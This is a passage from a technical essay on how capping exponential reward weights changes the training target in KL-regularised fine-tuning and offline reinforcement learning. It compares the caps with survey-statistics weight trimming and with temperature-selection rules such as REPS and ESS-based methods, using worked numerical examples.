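The rest follows from the identity used earlier to find the best distribution for a KL-regularised goal, which holds for any reward. Write r_c for the capped reward min(r, β log c), and Z_c for the average capped weight under the sampler. Then

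E_q[r_c] − β · KL(q ‖ μ) = β log Z_c − β · KL(q ‖ p_c), where p_c = μ · min(exp(r/β), c) / Z_c

The left side is largest when q equals p_c. The target distribution of the capped loss is therefore exactly the target of KL-regularised training on the capped reward. (A network that can't represent p_c still ends up at a projection of it, as with uncapped weights.)

Responses with rewards below the ceiling β log c keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the uncapped target. All responses above the ceiling get the same weight, so their relative probabilities in the capped target are the same as in the sampler. For example, if the sampler produces a mediocre response just over the ceiling ten times as often as an excellent one, the mediocre response is also ten times as likely under the capped target.

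Other changes to the weights also amount to changes in the reward, because a weight w always corresponds to a reward of β log w. For example, taking the square root of every weight halves every reward, which is the same as doubling the temperature. A higher temperature shrinks all differences in reward, while a cap removes only the differences above one level.

With pass/fail rewards, a cap and a higher temperature have the same effect on a prompt, because both only reduce the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones. For the prompt that the sampler answers correctly one time in ten, with β = 0.2 and no baseline, correct answers have a weight of 148 and wrong ones a weight of 1. A cap of 20 effectively lowers the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.60, so the target is correct 69% of the time instead of 94%. Raising the temperature β to 0.33 instead gives the same target.

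### How the baseline moves the ceiling

Most methods put the advantage r − V(x) in the exponent, where V(x) is the baseline for the prompt. The capped weight is then

min(exp((r − V(x))/β), c) = exp(−V(x)/β) · exp(min(r, V(x) + β log c)/β)

The factor exp(−V(x)/β) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from the target, leaving a reward ceiling of V(x) + β log c that differs from prompt to prompt. If the trainer also divides the advantages by a standard deviation σ, the ceiling becomes V(x) + σβ log c.

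With β = 0.2 and a cap of 20, the ceiling is 0.60 above the prompt's average reward. On the prompt with a 10% success rate, a correct answer therefore counts as if its reward were 0.70, and the target is correct 79% of the time instead of 94%. On a prompt with a 90% success rate, the ceiling is 1.50, which no answer reaches, so the cap has no effect. This cap reduces the credit for correct answers only on prompts that the sampler gets right less than 40% of the time.

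The cap also changes how much each prompt counts. When the loss omits the normaliser, the hard prompt's average weight drops from 9.5 to 2.5, while the easy prompt's stays at 1.5. The hard prompt then counts 1.7 times as much as the easy one, down from 6.4 times.

Some researchers want this effect. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, study a reinforcement-learning method that multiplies each token's gradient by its advantage times its likelihood ratio. They found that these products had a long positive tail on prompts that the model solved less than 30% of the time and a long negative tail on prompts that it solved more than 70% of the time. They limit the product to a symmetric range so that very hard and very easy prompts have less influence, because earlier work had found that training on prompts of medium difficulty improves a model most. A token outside their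 range contributes no gradient, whereas a response whose weight exceeds a cap still contributes, with weight c. Exponential weights are never negative, so a cap on them acts only on the positive tail, which comes mostly from hard prompts.

### The batch of eight with a cap of 5

The batch of eight responses from the discussion of effective sample size had a temperature of 0.5, so with a cap of 5, the ceiling on the advantage is 0.5 · log 5, or 0.805.

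| Advantage | Advantage after the cap | Share of weight, uncapped | Share of weight, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 16.6% | 33.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.805 | 67.4% | 34.0% |

The cap raises the effective sample size from 2.0 to 3.8 and lowers the weighted mean advantage from 1.16 to 0.81. Only the top response exceeded the cap, but every other response's share of the total weight roughly doubles. The top response had four times the weight of the second best, and now the two are almost tied.

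Doubling the temperature to 1 would give similar summary figures to the cap, with an ESS of 4.4 and a mean advantage of 0.70, but would weight individual responses differently. The best response would still have twice the weight of the second best, while the ratio of the second best's weight to the third's would fall from 2.2 to 1.5. The cap keeps that ratio at 2.2 but makes the top two weights almost equal. Whether the difference between the top two is worth keeping depends on how far the highest scores can be trusted.

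As an example of the trade-off, suppose a large sample has normally distributed rewards, the temperature is half a standard deviation, and the baseline is the mean reward. The uncapped target then has a mean reward two standard deviations above the sampler's and an ESS fraction of 1.8%. A cap of 20 puts the reward ceiling 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which about 7% of the sampler's responses exceed. This cap raises the ESS fraction to 29% but lowers the target's mean reward to 1.26 standard deviations above the sampler's.

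Lowering the temperature β doesn't recover the reward lost to the cap. If the trainer halves β again and keeps the cap at 20, the ceiling drops to 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, because it is proportional to β. The target's mean reward also drops, to 1.10 standard deviations above the sampler's, whereas without a cap the same change would have raised it from 2 to 4. As β approaches zero, the ceiling falls to the baseline and the capped weights become a filter that keeps everything above average.

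### A limit on how much more likely a response may become

A trainer could leave the reward unchanged and instead require that no response be more than k times as probable under the model as under the sampler. Training then maximises the original objective, E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ μ), subject to q(y) ≤ k · μ(y) for every response y. The solution is again a capped target p_c, with c chosen so that c/Z_c = k.

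To prove this, split each reward into the capped reward r_c and the excess e above the ceiling, so that r = r_c + e. Then

E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ μ) = (E_q[r_c] − β · KL(q ‖ μ)) + E_q[e]

The bracket is largest at p_c, by the result above. The last term can't exceed k · E_μ[e], because q is never more than k times μ. p_c reaches this bound because the capped weight is c wherever the excess is positive, so p_c = (c/Z_c) · μ = k · μ there. Since p_c maximises both terms, it maximises their sum.

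As c rises from the smallest weight to the largest, c/Z_c rises from 1 to the largest value of the uncapped density ratio p/μ. Every limit k in that range therefore corresponds to some cap, so capping the weights and limiting the density ratio give the same family of solutions. A capped target is the best distribution for a truncated reward, and also for the full reward if no response's probability may grow by more than a factor of k.

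c and k differ because c caps the weights before normalisation, while k caps the ratio of two probability distributions. Dividing c by the average capped weight, Z_c, gives k, and Z_c varies between prompts. With β = 0.2, a cap of 20 and no baseline, Z_c is 2.9 on the prompt with a 10% success rate and 18.1 on the one with 90%. The same cap lets correct answers become 6.9 times as probable on the hard prompt and 1.1 times as probable on the easy one.

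The effect of a raw cap without a baseline also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward at β = 0.2 multiplies every weight by 148. Even wrong answers then exceed the cap of 20, so every weight is cut to 20 and training reduces to plain imitation. A limit of k gives the same target before and after such a shift. Subtracting a baseline also removes the dependence on the starting point, but Z_c still varies with the spread of the rewards.

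In the batch of eight, the average capped weight is 1.84, so a cap of 5 corresponds to k = 2.7. The top response's share is 34%, which is 2.7 times the 12.5% it would have under equal weights. A trainer can also impose a limit k directly on a group of n responses by lowering every share above k/n to k/n, spreading the surplus over the other responses in proportion to their weights, and repeating until no share exceeds k/n. Survey statisticians often trim in a similar way, redistributing the surplus to other respondents so that the weights still add up to the population size.

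### Repeated rounds

Many methods train in rounds, with each new model producing the responses for the next. Assume that the model matches its target exactly each time, and that the reward, the baseline, the temperature and the cap all stay fixed. Every round multiplies the current distribution by the same capped weight, so after T rounds the target is proportional to

μ · min(exp(r/β), c)^T = μ · min(exp(r/(β/T)), c^T)

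This is the target of a single round with temperature β/T and cap c^T. The ceiling of that round is (β/T) · log(c^T) = β log c, the same as before. Further rounds sharpen the distinctions between responses below the ceiling but create none between responses above it. If the sampler can produce responses above the ceiling, the model ends up producing only those, in the sampler's original proportions.

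The result changes if the trainer recomputes the baseline each round as the current model's average reward. A capped weight never falls as the reward rises, so each round raises the average reward unless all the responses the model still produces have equal weights. A higher average raises the reward at which the cap takes effect, so responses that tied at the cap in one round can get different weights in the next.

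Suppose the eight responses in the batch are the only possible ones and start out equally likely. After one round with a cap of 5, the average advantage, measured on the original scale, is 0.81. If the baseline is then recomputed, the next ceiling is 0.81 + 0.80 = 1.61. The best response has an advantage of only 1.5, so the cap has no effect in the second round.

| | Best response, round 1 | Best response, round 2 | Second best, round 1 | Second best, round 2 |
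|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 67% | 93% | 17% | 6% |
| Cap of 5, fixed baseline | 34% | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| Cap of 5, recomputed baseline | 34% | 76% | 34% | 19% |

With the fixed baseline, the best response would still be only 1.1 times as probable as the second best after ten rounds, compared with about 1.2 million times without a cap.

When the set of responses is finite, the fits are exact and the cap is at least 1, recomputing the baseline each round eventually leads the model to the best response. Any response whose reward stays below the average loses probability relative to the best response in every round, so the average can settle only at the highest reward. A limit k on the density ratio behaves similarly if the trainer reapplies it each round, because the equivalent raw cap k · Z_c grows as the model improves. The raw cap and the ratio limit are indistinguishable in a single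 round, but they differ over many rounds. With a fixed reward and baseline, the raw cap permanently limits how far the model can improve, while the ratio limit only slows the improvement.

Huang, Liu and Chen prove a related result for sequential decisions. In their algorithm, each round multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of its recomputed advantage, and a clipping rule limits the size of the advantages. If costs are bounded, the distance from the optimal policy shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. With a suitable regulariser, it shrinks geometrically. Their proof doesn't cover a cap on individual weights, because when the advantages in a situation are too large, the rule scales them all down by the same factor. This amounts to raising the temperature there, so no two actions become tied. Their practical method clips each token separately, and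 they present it as an approximation to the algorithm in the proof.

In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), Peng and colleagues refit the baseline every round to the 50,000 most recent samples. They collect about 2,000 new samples per round, so the baseline averages over roughly the last 25 policies. The ceiling therefore lags behind the current policy's performance.

In Direct Advantage Regression, He and colleagues recompute the baseline and the standard deviation of the advantages every round. As the model's responses become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantage at which the cap applies moves closer to the mean, so a similar share of responses reaches the cap in every round.

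### What the cap is said to be for

The papers that use a cap describe it as a numerical safeguard. AWR's cap keeps gradients from exploding, and He and colleagues give the same reason for theirs. They cap the product of the advantage weight and the correction towards the reference model, and say this also keeps gradients from vanishing when the model has little confidence in its responses. Because the cap applies to the product, a response reaches it at a lower advantage the more the reference model favours that response.

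Implicit Q-learning, a method for training robots from logged data alone, caps its weights at 100. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) states only that the cap follows earlier work, *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), in which Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues clipped their weights at 100 "to prevent numerical instability". They kept the same cap while trying temperatures that differed by a factor of up to 300, so the distance above the baseline at which an action's weight reached the cap varied by the same factor.

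The most recent example is MAPEX, which builds robot controllers that balance two goals, such as speed and energy use, from controllers trained for one goal each. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) describes the method's cap on the weights as a threshold "to ensure numerical stability".

None of these explanations mentions that the cap changes the objective. The published settings make it possible to calculate where each ceiling lies.

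| Method and task | Temperature β | Cap c | Ceiling above the baseline, β log c |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR, all tasks | 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Implicit Q-learning, walking and running | 0.33 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning, mazes | 0.1 | 100 | 0.46 |
| Direct Advantage Regression | 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| MAPEX, hopping robot | 0.1 | 20 | 0.30 |
| MAPEX, two-legged walker | 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 |
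| MAPEX, swimmer | 1.0 | 20 | 3.0 |
| MAPEX, four-legged robot | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| MAPEX, running robot | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

Each ceiling is in the units of its method's advantages, so most rows aren't comparable with one another, but some ceilings are clearly low. For Direct Advantage Regression, the table uses the settings that did best in the method's own tests. With those settings, about 44% of responses reach the cap if the rescaled advantages are normally distributed and we ignore the reference-model factor. The objective then hardly separates a response slightly above average from the best in the batch.

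In the maze tasks, implicit Q-learning penalizes the robot one point for each time step before it reaches the goal, and the ceiling is less than half of that penalty. The method's baseline is deliberately set above the average value of the logged actions, though, so fewer actions reach the ceiling than would with an ordinary average. The policy doesn't affect this baseline, so the ceiling doesn't rise as the policy improves.

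MAPEX has the lowest caps. Its baseline is the estimated value of the action the new controller would take. With a cap of 1, every logged action at least as good as the controller's own gets a weight of 1, however much better it is. As the controller improves, fewer logged actions reach the cap. The cap also makes the target depend on the controller being trained, because the baseline no longer cancels out in each situation as it would without a cap.

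A cap needed only for numerical safety could be far higher. The usual 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about e^88.7. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 4.5 is enough to exceed that limit, but a cap of a billion would prevent the overflow. Exploding gradients are a more serious concern, since one weight of a million can ruin an update. Dividing the weights by their total also prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 1. It leaves the relative weights within a prompt unchanged but introduces the small-group bias described earlier. A single response can still hold 67% of the total, as in the batch of eight. A low cap prevents both exploding gradients and dominance by one response, but only preventing dominance requires changing the target.

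### Is "bias" the right word?

Survey statisticians say that trimming introduces bias and reduces variance. In the earlier survey, city dwellers had weights of 500 and villagers had weights of 5,000. Suppose the country has ten million of each, and that city dwellers earn 20,000 a year on average and villagers 10,000. The weighted average is then close to the true figure of 15,000. If the statistician caps the weights at 2,000, the villagers in the sample represent only four million people, and the estimate rises to about 17,100. Interviewing more people at the same rates and with the same cap doesn't remove this error. It is a bias in the strict sense because the country had a true average income before the survey, which a census could measure.

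The word "bias" fits equally well when the goal is to estimate a particular policy's performance from logged data. The weights are then likelihood ratios, and the policy's true performance is a fixed quantity. According to *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019), clipping these weights leaves a gap between the estimate and the true performance, which has to be estimated separately. Some researchers bound the gap with a general inequality, which can be loose in practice. Others estimate it with a model of the rewards, which requires its own assumptions.

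One can argue that reward weights are no different. A trainer who has chosen a reward and a temperature has defined a target p, but the capped loss leads to p_c instead, even with unlimited data. In the example with normal rewards, the mean reward under p_c is 0.74 standard deviations lower than under p. On this view, the cap is a compromise, and the trainer accepts the lower mean reward because the sample is small.

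The opposing argument is that nothing outside the method makes p the correct target. Trainers choose the temperature: Peng and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 for every task, and Thakar and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 1.0 depending on the robot. A different temperature gives a different target, and nobody would call one of these targets a biased version of another. The same reasoning applies to the capped target, which is the exact optimum for a capped reward, and also for the original reward under a limit on the density ratio. On this view, the cap is part of the objective, and "bias" wrongly suggests that training has missed a true value.

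Capping the weights changes the target distribution, and whether that change is an error depends on whether something other than the weighting rule fixes the target. If the reward is the log-likelihood of some evidence and the temperature β is 1, the uncapped target p is the posterior given by Bayes' rule, so capping the weights gives a wrong posterior. The target is also fixed if a trainer has promised to deliver the optimum for a stated reward and temperature, for example to compare two algorithms on the same objective. If the trainer adjusts both β and the cap c until the model performs well, neither the capped nor the uncapped target is more correct than the other.

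The effect of a cap can fairly be called a bias if the trainer would remove the cap given unlimited responses and batches of any size, because the uncapped target is then the goal. A trainer who would keep the cap even then has a different objective. By their stated reasons, most of the papers above treat the uncapped target as the goal, since a large enough batch would dilute any single extreme weight. MAPEX's cap of 1 is hard to explain that way, because it gives the same weight to every action at least as good as the controller's own, which is a decision about what the controller should imitate.

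## How should the cap or the temperature be chosen?

Survey statisticians set a cap where they expect the fall in random error to outweigh the added bias. Most fine-tuning researchers adopt a cap from earlier work or try several and keep the one whose model scores best. A trainer can instead leave the weights uncapped and raise the temperature β until the effective sample size (ESS) is acceptable. In the batch of eight responses, the two approaches reduce reward by about the same amount for the same ESS, but they spread the weight differently.

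### What survey statisticians minimise

The mean squared error (MSE) of an estimate is its average squared distance from the true value, which equals its variance plus its squared bias. Trimming is worthwhile if it lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs a test of schoolchildren called the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It trims the weights of schools and students. NCES's *School and Student Weight Trimming Adjustments for the 2014 Assessment* gives a lower MSE as the goal, but assumes that trimming achieves it.

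The most direct procedure estimates the MSE at many possible caps. Brenda Cox and Daniel McGrath proposed it in 1981, and Frank Potter developed it further. Elliott, in *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming* (2008), writes the quantity to be minimised as

MSE_t = (θ_t − θ_T)² + V(θ_t)

Here θ_t is the estimate at trimming level t, θ_T is the estimate with no trimming, and V is the estimated variance. The search has four steps:

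1. List trimming levels that run from equal weights to no trimming.
2. Compute the estimate and its variance at each level.
3. Treat the untrimmed estimate as the truth, and count the squared difference from it as squared bias.
4. Keep the level with the smallest total.

A survey produces many estimates from one set of weights, and the best cap for estimating average income may be a poor one for estimating unemployment. *Weight Adjustment Methods and Their Impact on Sample-Based Inference* (Henry, 2011) reports that Potter therefore tried twenty trimming levels on several variables. He ranked the levels for each variable and chose the one with the best average rank.

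The third step overstates the bias because the untrimmed estimate is also noisy, so the two estimates would differ even if trimming caused no bias. In one application, Elliott corrects for this with a formula from Kish. He subtracts the variance of the difference between the two estimates and replaces any negative result with zero.

### Rules that use only the weights

Most other procedures ignore the survey answers. The simplest sets the cap at the median weight plus a multiple of the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the weights. *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys* (Potter and Zheng, 2015) tested multiples of 4 and 5. According to Henry, the US National Immunization Survey used 6. *Developing survey weights to ensure representativeness in a national, matched cohort study* (2024), on Long Covid in children and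 young people, used 3.

Potter also described a rule that fits a skewed distribution, the inverted beta, to the weights. In Potter and Zheng's version, the cap is the value that a weight drawn from the fitted distribution would exceed with probability 0.01.

An older NAEP rule caps each squared weight at ten times the average squared weight, which limits how much any one respondent can contribute to the variance.

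NCES's *Trimming of School Base Weights* describes a different rule, which NAEP uses for schools. A school that opened after NCES drew up its main list can enter the sample through a separate list of new schools, sometimes with a far larger weight than it would have had on the main list. NCES caps the weight at three times what it would have been on the main list. In 2013 NCES trimmed the weights of 37 of the 377 schools drawn from the list of new schools, with 8 at grade 4, 29 at grade 8 and none at grade 12. None of the 37 were private schools.

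The school rule corrects weights that the survey's designers did not intend. It has no obvious counterpart for reward weights, because the exponential formula is meant to give high-scoring responses large weights.

### Redistributing the trimmed weight

When statisticians spread the trimmed weight over the other respondents to preserve the population total, they can push another weight over the limit and have to trim and redistribute again.

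Suppose the limit for the batch of eight is twice the mean weight, or 7.4. Cutting the top weight from 20.1 to 7.4 frees 12.6, and sharing this among the other seven multiplies each of their weights by 2.3. The second-largest weight rises from 5.0 to 11.4, which is over the limit. Cutting it to 7.4 as well and sharing out the new surplus raises the third-largest to 7.0, which is under the limit, so the process stops.

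The Long Covid study instead multiplied all its weights, including the trimmed ones, by a single factor that restored the original total. This is simpler, but it lifts the trimmed weights back above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 14.2 on the batch, a common factor leaves the ESS at 2.4, while giving the surplus only to the other responses raises it to 3.1. A plain cap in a training loss is equivalent to the common factor, because the target distribution depends only on the relative weights.

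### How well the survey rules work

Potter and Zheng tested four rules on data for 72,516 American census tracts (small areas used for statistics), where they knew the true answers. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 tracts, giving larger tracts a higher chance of selection. The design effect from unequal weights averaged 1.35 but reached 23.8 in the worst sample. All four rules lowered the average to about 1.22 and consistently added less than 1% bias.

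Trimming lowered the MSE for the three variables that were only weakly correlated with the weights, but could raise it for the other two. Those two were large where the weights were small, so the unequal weights had been making their estimates more accurate, as in the tax-return survey. Potter and Zheng recommend checking a trimming rule against existing data when weights and outcomes may be strongly correlated.

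The median-plus-IQR caps were almost the same in every sample, because one huge weight hardly moves a median or a quartile. Such a weight raised the caps under the NAEP and fitted-curve rules, so those rules trimmed less strictly in the samples with the most extreme weights. Potter and Zheng applied each rule only once per sample and suggest that repeating it might have helped.

Elliott's alternative uses the survey answers to determine how much to trim. He sorts respondents into groups with similar weights. A suitable cap gives the same estimate as a model in which all groups above some weight have the same average answer. He computes how probable each way of merging neighbouring groups is, given the data, and averages the resulting estimates in proportion to these probabilities. The method merges the groups with the largest weights if their answers are similar, which makes the estimate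 more precise, and keeps them separate if their answers differ.

Elliott compared his method with fixed caps in simulated surveys of 100 and 500 people, in which the largest weight was 13.9 times the average. A cap of three times the average weight reduced the root mean squared error by up to 37% when answers varied widely within groups. When answers barely varied within groups and the groups with the largest weights differed from one another, the same cap multiplied the error by as much as 416. The version of his method that improved most reduced the error by up to 30% and never increased it by more than 17%.

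By analogy, a cap on reward weights does little harm if the best responses all push the model's parameters in much the same direction. Eight responses are too few to test this for a single prompt, but a trainer could compare gradients across a batch.

### The rules on the batch of eight

The weights in the batch have a median of 0.95 and an IQR of 3.3. The table shows each rule applied as a cap without redistribution.

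| Rule | Cap | ESS | Mean advantage | Best response's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 2.0 | 1.16 | 67% |
| Older NAEP rule | 23.3 | 2.0 | 1.16 | 67% |
| Median + 6 IQR | 20.9 | 2.0 | 1.16 | 67% |
| Fixed cap of 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.16 | 67% |
| Median + 5 IQR | 17.6 | 2.2 | 1.13 | 64% |
| Median + 4 IQR | 14.2 | 2.4 | 1.08 | 59% |
| Three times the mean | 11.2 | 2.8 | 1.01 | 54% |
| Median + 3 IQR | 10.9 | 2.8 | 1.01 | 53% |
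| Fixed cap of 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 34% |

Even the strictest survey rule leaves one response with more than half the weight. A fixed cap of 20, the usual choice in the fine-tuning papers, changes almost nothing because the largest weight is 20.1. The older NAEP rule could only work on a pooled batch. It can never trim a group of ten or fewer, because one squared weight can't exceed the sum of all the squares.

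The IQR rule is also unstable for small groups, because the cap can depend heavily on how the quartiles are calculated. Using the medians of the lower and upper halves of the list as the quartiles gives the cap of 14.2, but software that interpolates between neighbouring weights gives 11.3 for the same batch.

With pass/fail rewards, the IQR rule can remove the reward's effect on the weights. If only one response in eight is correct, the median and both quartiles equal the weight of a wrong answer. The IQR is then zero, so the cap equals that weight and the correct answer counts no more than a wrong one. In large groups, this happens whenever the success rate is below 25%, which includes the hard prompts where a correct answer is most informative.

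For continuous scores, however, the IQR rule has an advantage over a fixed cap. If every weight for a prompt doubles, the IQR cap doubles too, so the target doesn't depend on the baseline or on whether the loss includes the normaliser.

The estimated-MSE search is less helpful here, because its result depends on the variance formula. The next table applies the search to the mean advantage using two formulas. The first, standard in survey software, multiplies each response's squared share of the weight by its squared distance from the weighted mean, then sums these products. The second, Kish's, divides the plain variance of the advantages (0.7) by the ESS.

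| Cap | Squared bias | Variance, survey formula | MSE | Variance, Kish | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 14.2 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| 9 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.226 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.066 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.306 |
| Equal weights | 1.344 | 0.088 | 1.432 | 0.088 | 1.432 |

The search selects no cap with the survey formula and a cap of about 9 with Kish's. The survey formula underestimates the variance for this batch because the top response pulls the weighted mean so close to itself that its own deviation is small. If that response had all the weight, the estimated variance would be zero. Kish's formula avoids this problem but wrongly assumes that the weights are unrelated to the advantages.

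The best cap also depends on what the trainer wants to estimate. If a component of the gradient is unrelated to reward, equal weights would cause no bias and give the lowest variance. A gradient has millions of components, so no single cap minimises the error for all of them. Judging a cap by the trained model's performance avoids this problem but requires a training run for each value tried.

### Tests of the cap in fine-tuning

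He et al. compared different caps for Direct Advantage Regression while keeping the temperature fixed. With each cap, they trained Qwen2-7B to be a helpful assistant, using rewards from the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The larger model then compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the starting model's answers. A cap of 20 gave better results than either tighter or looser caps. With that cap, a separate judge, GPT-4-Turbo, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 92.7% of the time.

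The same model supplied the rewards and judged the caps. The comparison therefore shows which cap scored best with that judge, but it could not show whether a cap helped the trained model exploit the judge's mistakes.

The result is also hard to explain by a change in the target distribution. At the temperature they used, 0.05, doubling the cap from 20 to 40 moves the point at which responses reach it only from 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations above the average. Almost the same responses reach the cap, so the target hardly changes. The average weight nearly doubles, which makes the gradients larger, but He and colleagues used the optimiser Adafactor, which largely cancels a constant change in gradient size. With plain gradient descent, a looser cap would act like a higher learning rate, so a fair comparison of caps should keep the average weight constant.

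*AttenA+* (2026) fine-tunes OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm, and gives slower movements more weight, regardless of reward. It compares caps of 1, 2, 3 and 5, where a cap of 1 makes all weights equal. A cap of 5 tended to hurt performance, which the paper attributes to unstable training and too much emphasis on noisy slow movements. The best weighting formula varied with the task, and on one group of tasks it also varied with the cap. These results are evidence against copying a cap from one setting to another, though they can't show which cap suits reward weights.

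Analysts in medical statistics often cap weights at a percentile. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022) uses the 95th percentile, which it calls "somewhat arbitrary", and suggests lowering the cap step by step to see how the results change. It warns that a lower cap also changes the population the estimate describes, much as capping reward weights changes the fine-tuning target.

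### Tests of the temperature

He et al. also varied the temperature (in their method, the sum of two penalty coefficients) with the cap fixed at 20. Across three runs per setting, a temperature of 0.05 did best, 0.01 and 0.03 came close, and only 0.1 was clearly worse.

With the cap, this tenfold change in temperature has much less effect than its size suggests. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for this method, the mean advantage under the capped target rises from 0.81 standard deviations at a temperature of 0.01 to 0.92 at 0.1. Without a cap, it would fall from 100 to 10. At all four settings, training comes close to imitating every above-average response equally, so the test provides little information about the effect of temperature alone.

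Three studies of simulated robots trained on logged data also found that the temperature mattered little:

- Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the temperature of advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and found "little to no impact on performance". Computing problems ended some of the runs early.
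- *State Advantage Weighting for Offline RL* (2022) tried 0.5, 3, 5 and 10 on two datasets with five runs each. Its method was insensitive to the change, while a parameter of the baseline mattered more.
- *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) used exponential weights to decide how often to sample each logged episode. Weighted sampling beat uniform sampling over a range of temperatures.

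Blondé and colleagues noted that other methods for logged data were hard to tune, and that performance varied most with the settings that control how much a method relies on the data. AWR's insensitivity is therefore not typical of the field. It also may not carry over to language models, whose responses are far more varied than a robot's movements.

He et al. recommend a higher temperature when the data or the reward model is unreliable. The advice is plausible but doesn't include a specific temperature.

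### Setting the temperature from a limit on divergence

Changing the temperature changes how the weights are computed, whereas a cap limits the largest weights afterwards. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, studied this choice for weights that make treated and untreated patients comparable. Trimming improved the results in some of their simulations, but they advise analysts to focus on the model that generates the weights. For reward weights, that model is a simple formula whose only adjustable parameter is the temperature, β.

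A very low β gives weight only to the best responses, while a very high β weights all responses almost equally. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) shows that the small differences in weight at a very high β are proportional to how far each reward is above or below the average. These differences are, up to a constant factor, the weights that an ordinary policy gradient uses.

Between these extremes, relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Jan Peters and two co-authors introduced in 2010, replaces the choice of β with the choice of a limit ε on the KL divergence. It maximises the average reward E_q[r] among all distributions q with KL(q ‖ μ) ≤ ε. By the identity that gave the exponential weights, E_q[r] is at most β log Z + β · KL(q ‖ μ) for every β. Any q within the limit therefore satisfies

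E_q[r] ≤ G(β) = βε + β log Z

The function G is the dual of the problem. Its value at each β is an upper bound on the reward that any permitted distribution can reach, and the lowest bound is the most informative. The slope of G is ε − KL(p ‖ μ), where p is the exponential target at that β, so G is lowest where KL(p ‖ μ) = ε. There p reaches the bound, so it is the best permitted distribution. In practice, the trainer replaces Z with the sample average of exp(r/β) and finds the minimum numerically. In the batch of eight, a limit of ε = 1 gives β = 0.5, the temperature used so far.

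Watson and Peters (2022), in *Inferring Smooth Control*, note that a suitable ε is hard to specify because it depends on the task and the number of dimensions. They also note that with few samples, the computed β may not satisfy the limit.

The batch illustrates the second problem. A weighting of n responses can't diverge from equal weights by more than log n, which is 2.08 for eight responses. If the trainer sets ε above this, G keeps falling as β approaches zero, and the best response receives all the weight. Smaller limits are unreliable too. If the eight advantages came from a normal distribution with the same spread, the true divergence at β = 0.5 would be 1.4, above the permitted 1.

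### Setting the temperature from the effective sample size

Watson and Peters propose two replacements that account for sample size. They developed both for robots that plan by simulating many action sequences and weighting them by reward.

Effective sample size policy search (ESSPS) chooses β so that the ESS is as close as possible to a target. The ESS increases with β, so bisection finds the right value. A target such as "at least four effective responses per prompt" is easier to interpret than a limit on KL divergence, but it has the weaknesses of the ESS formula discussed earlier.

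Choosing the temperature β to reach a target ESS within each group of responses isn't always possible. If five of eight responses pass and share the top reward, the ESS can't fall below 5 at any temperature, so a lower target is out of reach. The rule also ignores the size of the reward differences. Eight responses that score between 0.70 and 0.71 would get the same weights as eight whose scores follow the same pattern between 0 and 1, because β shrinks along with the differences. A group whose scores differ only by noise then affects the training target as strongly as one with real differences in quality. A minimum value for β would prevent this.

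Lower-bound policy search (LBPS) has no fixed target. It chooses β to maximise

estimated mean reward − R_max · √((1 − δ)/δ) / √ESS

R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The expression comes from a theorem that gives a lower bound on the true mean reward, valid with probability at least 1 − δ. Lowering β raises the first term but also reduces the ESS, which increases the penalty. The trainer chooses δ, and a smaller δ gives more cautious weights.

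With R_max set to 1.5 on the batch, δ = 0.5 gives β of about 0.48 and an ESS of 1.9. With δ = 0.1, β rises to about 1.65 and the ESS to 6.2. At this δ, the bound is −1.37, below the advantage of the worst response in the batch, so it gives no useful guarantee for a batch this small. It can still be used to choose β, but δ is then a tuning parameter, not a real probability. Watson and Peters also apply the bound to self-normalised weights, which the theorem doesn't cover, because they found the corresponding bound for those weights too conservative.

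Watson and Peters tested both rules on simulated tasks that included a humanoid standing up and a robot hand opening a door. With 1,024 simulated sequences per step, all the methods performed about equally well. With fewer sequences the results varied more, and an established method with a fixed temperature did particularly well, although its ESS was often close to 1. They suggest that it was effectively making a greedy random search. That method keeps the spread of its actions fixed, so it continues to explore even when it follows a single sample. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't preserve exploration in this way, because imitating one response makes the others less probable.

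In tests on standard optimisation problems, Watson and Peters also found that a method giving equal weight to its best samples kept its variety longer than ESSPS did, which can lead to better solutions. They conclude that the ESS doesn't fully describe how such methods behave.

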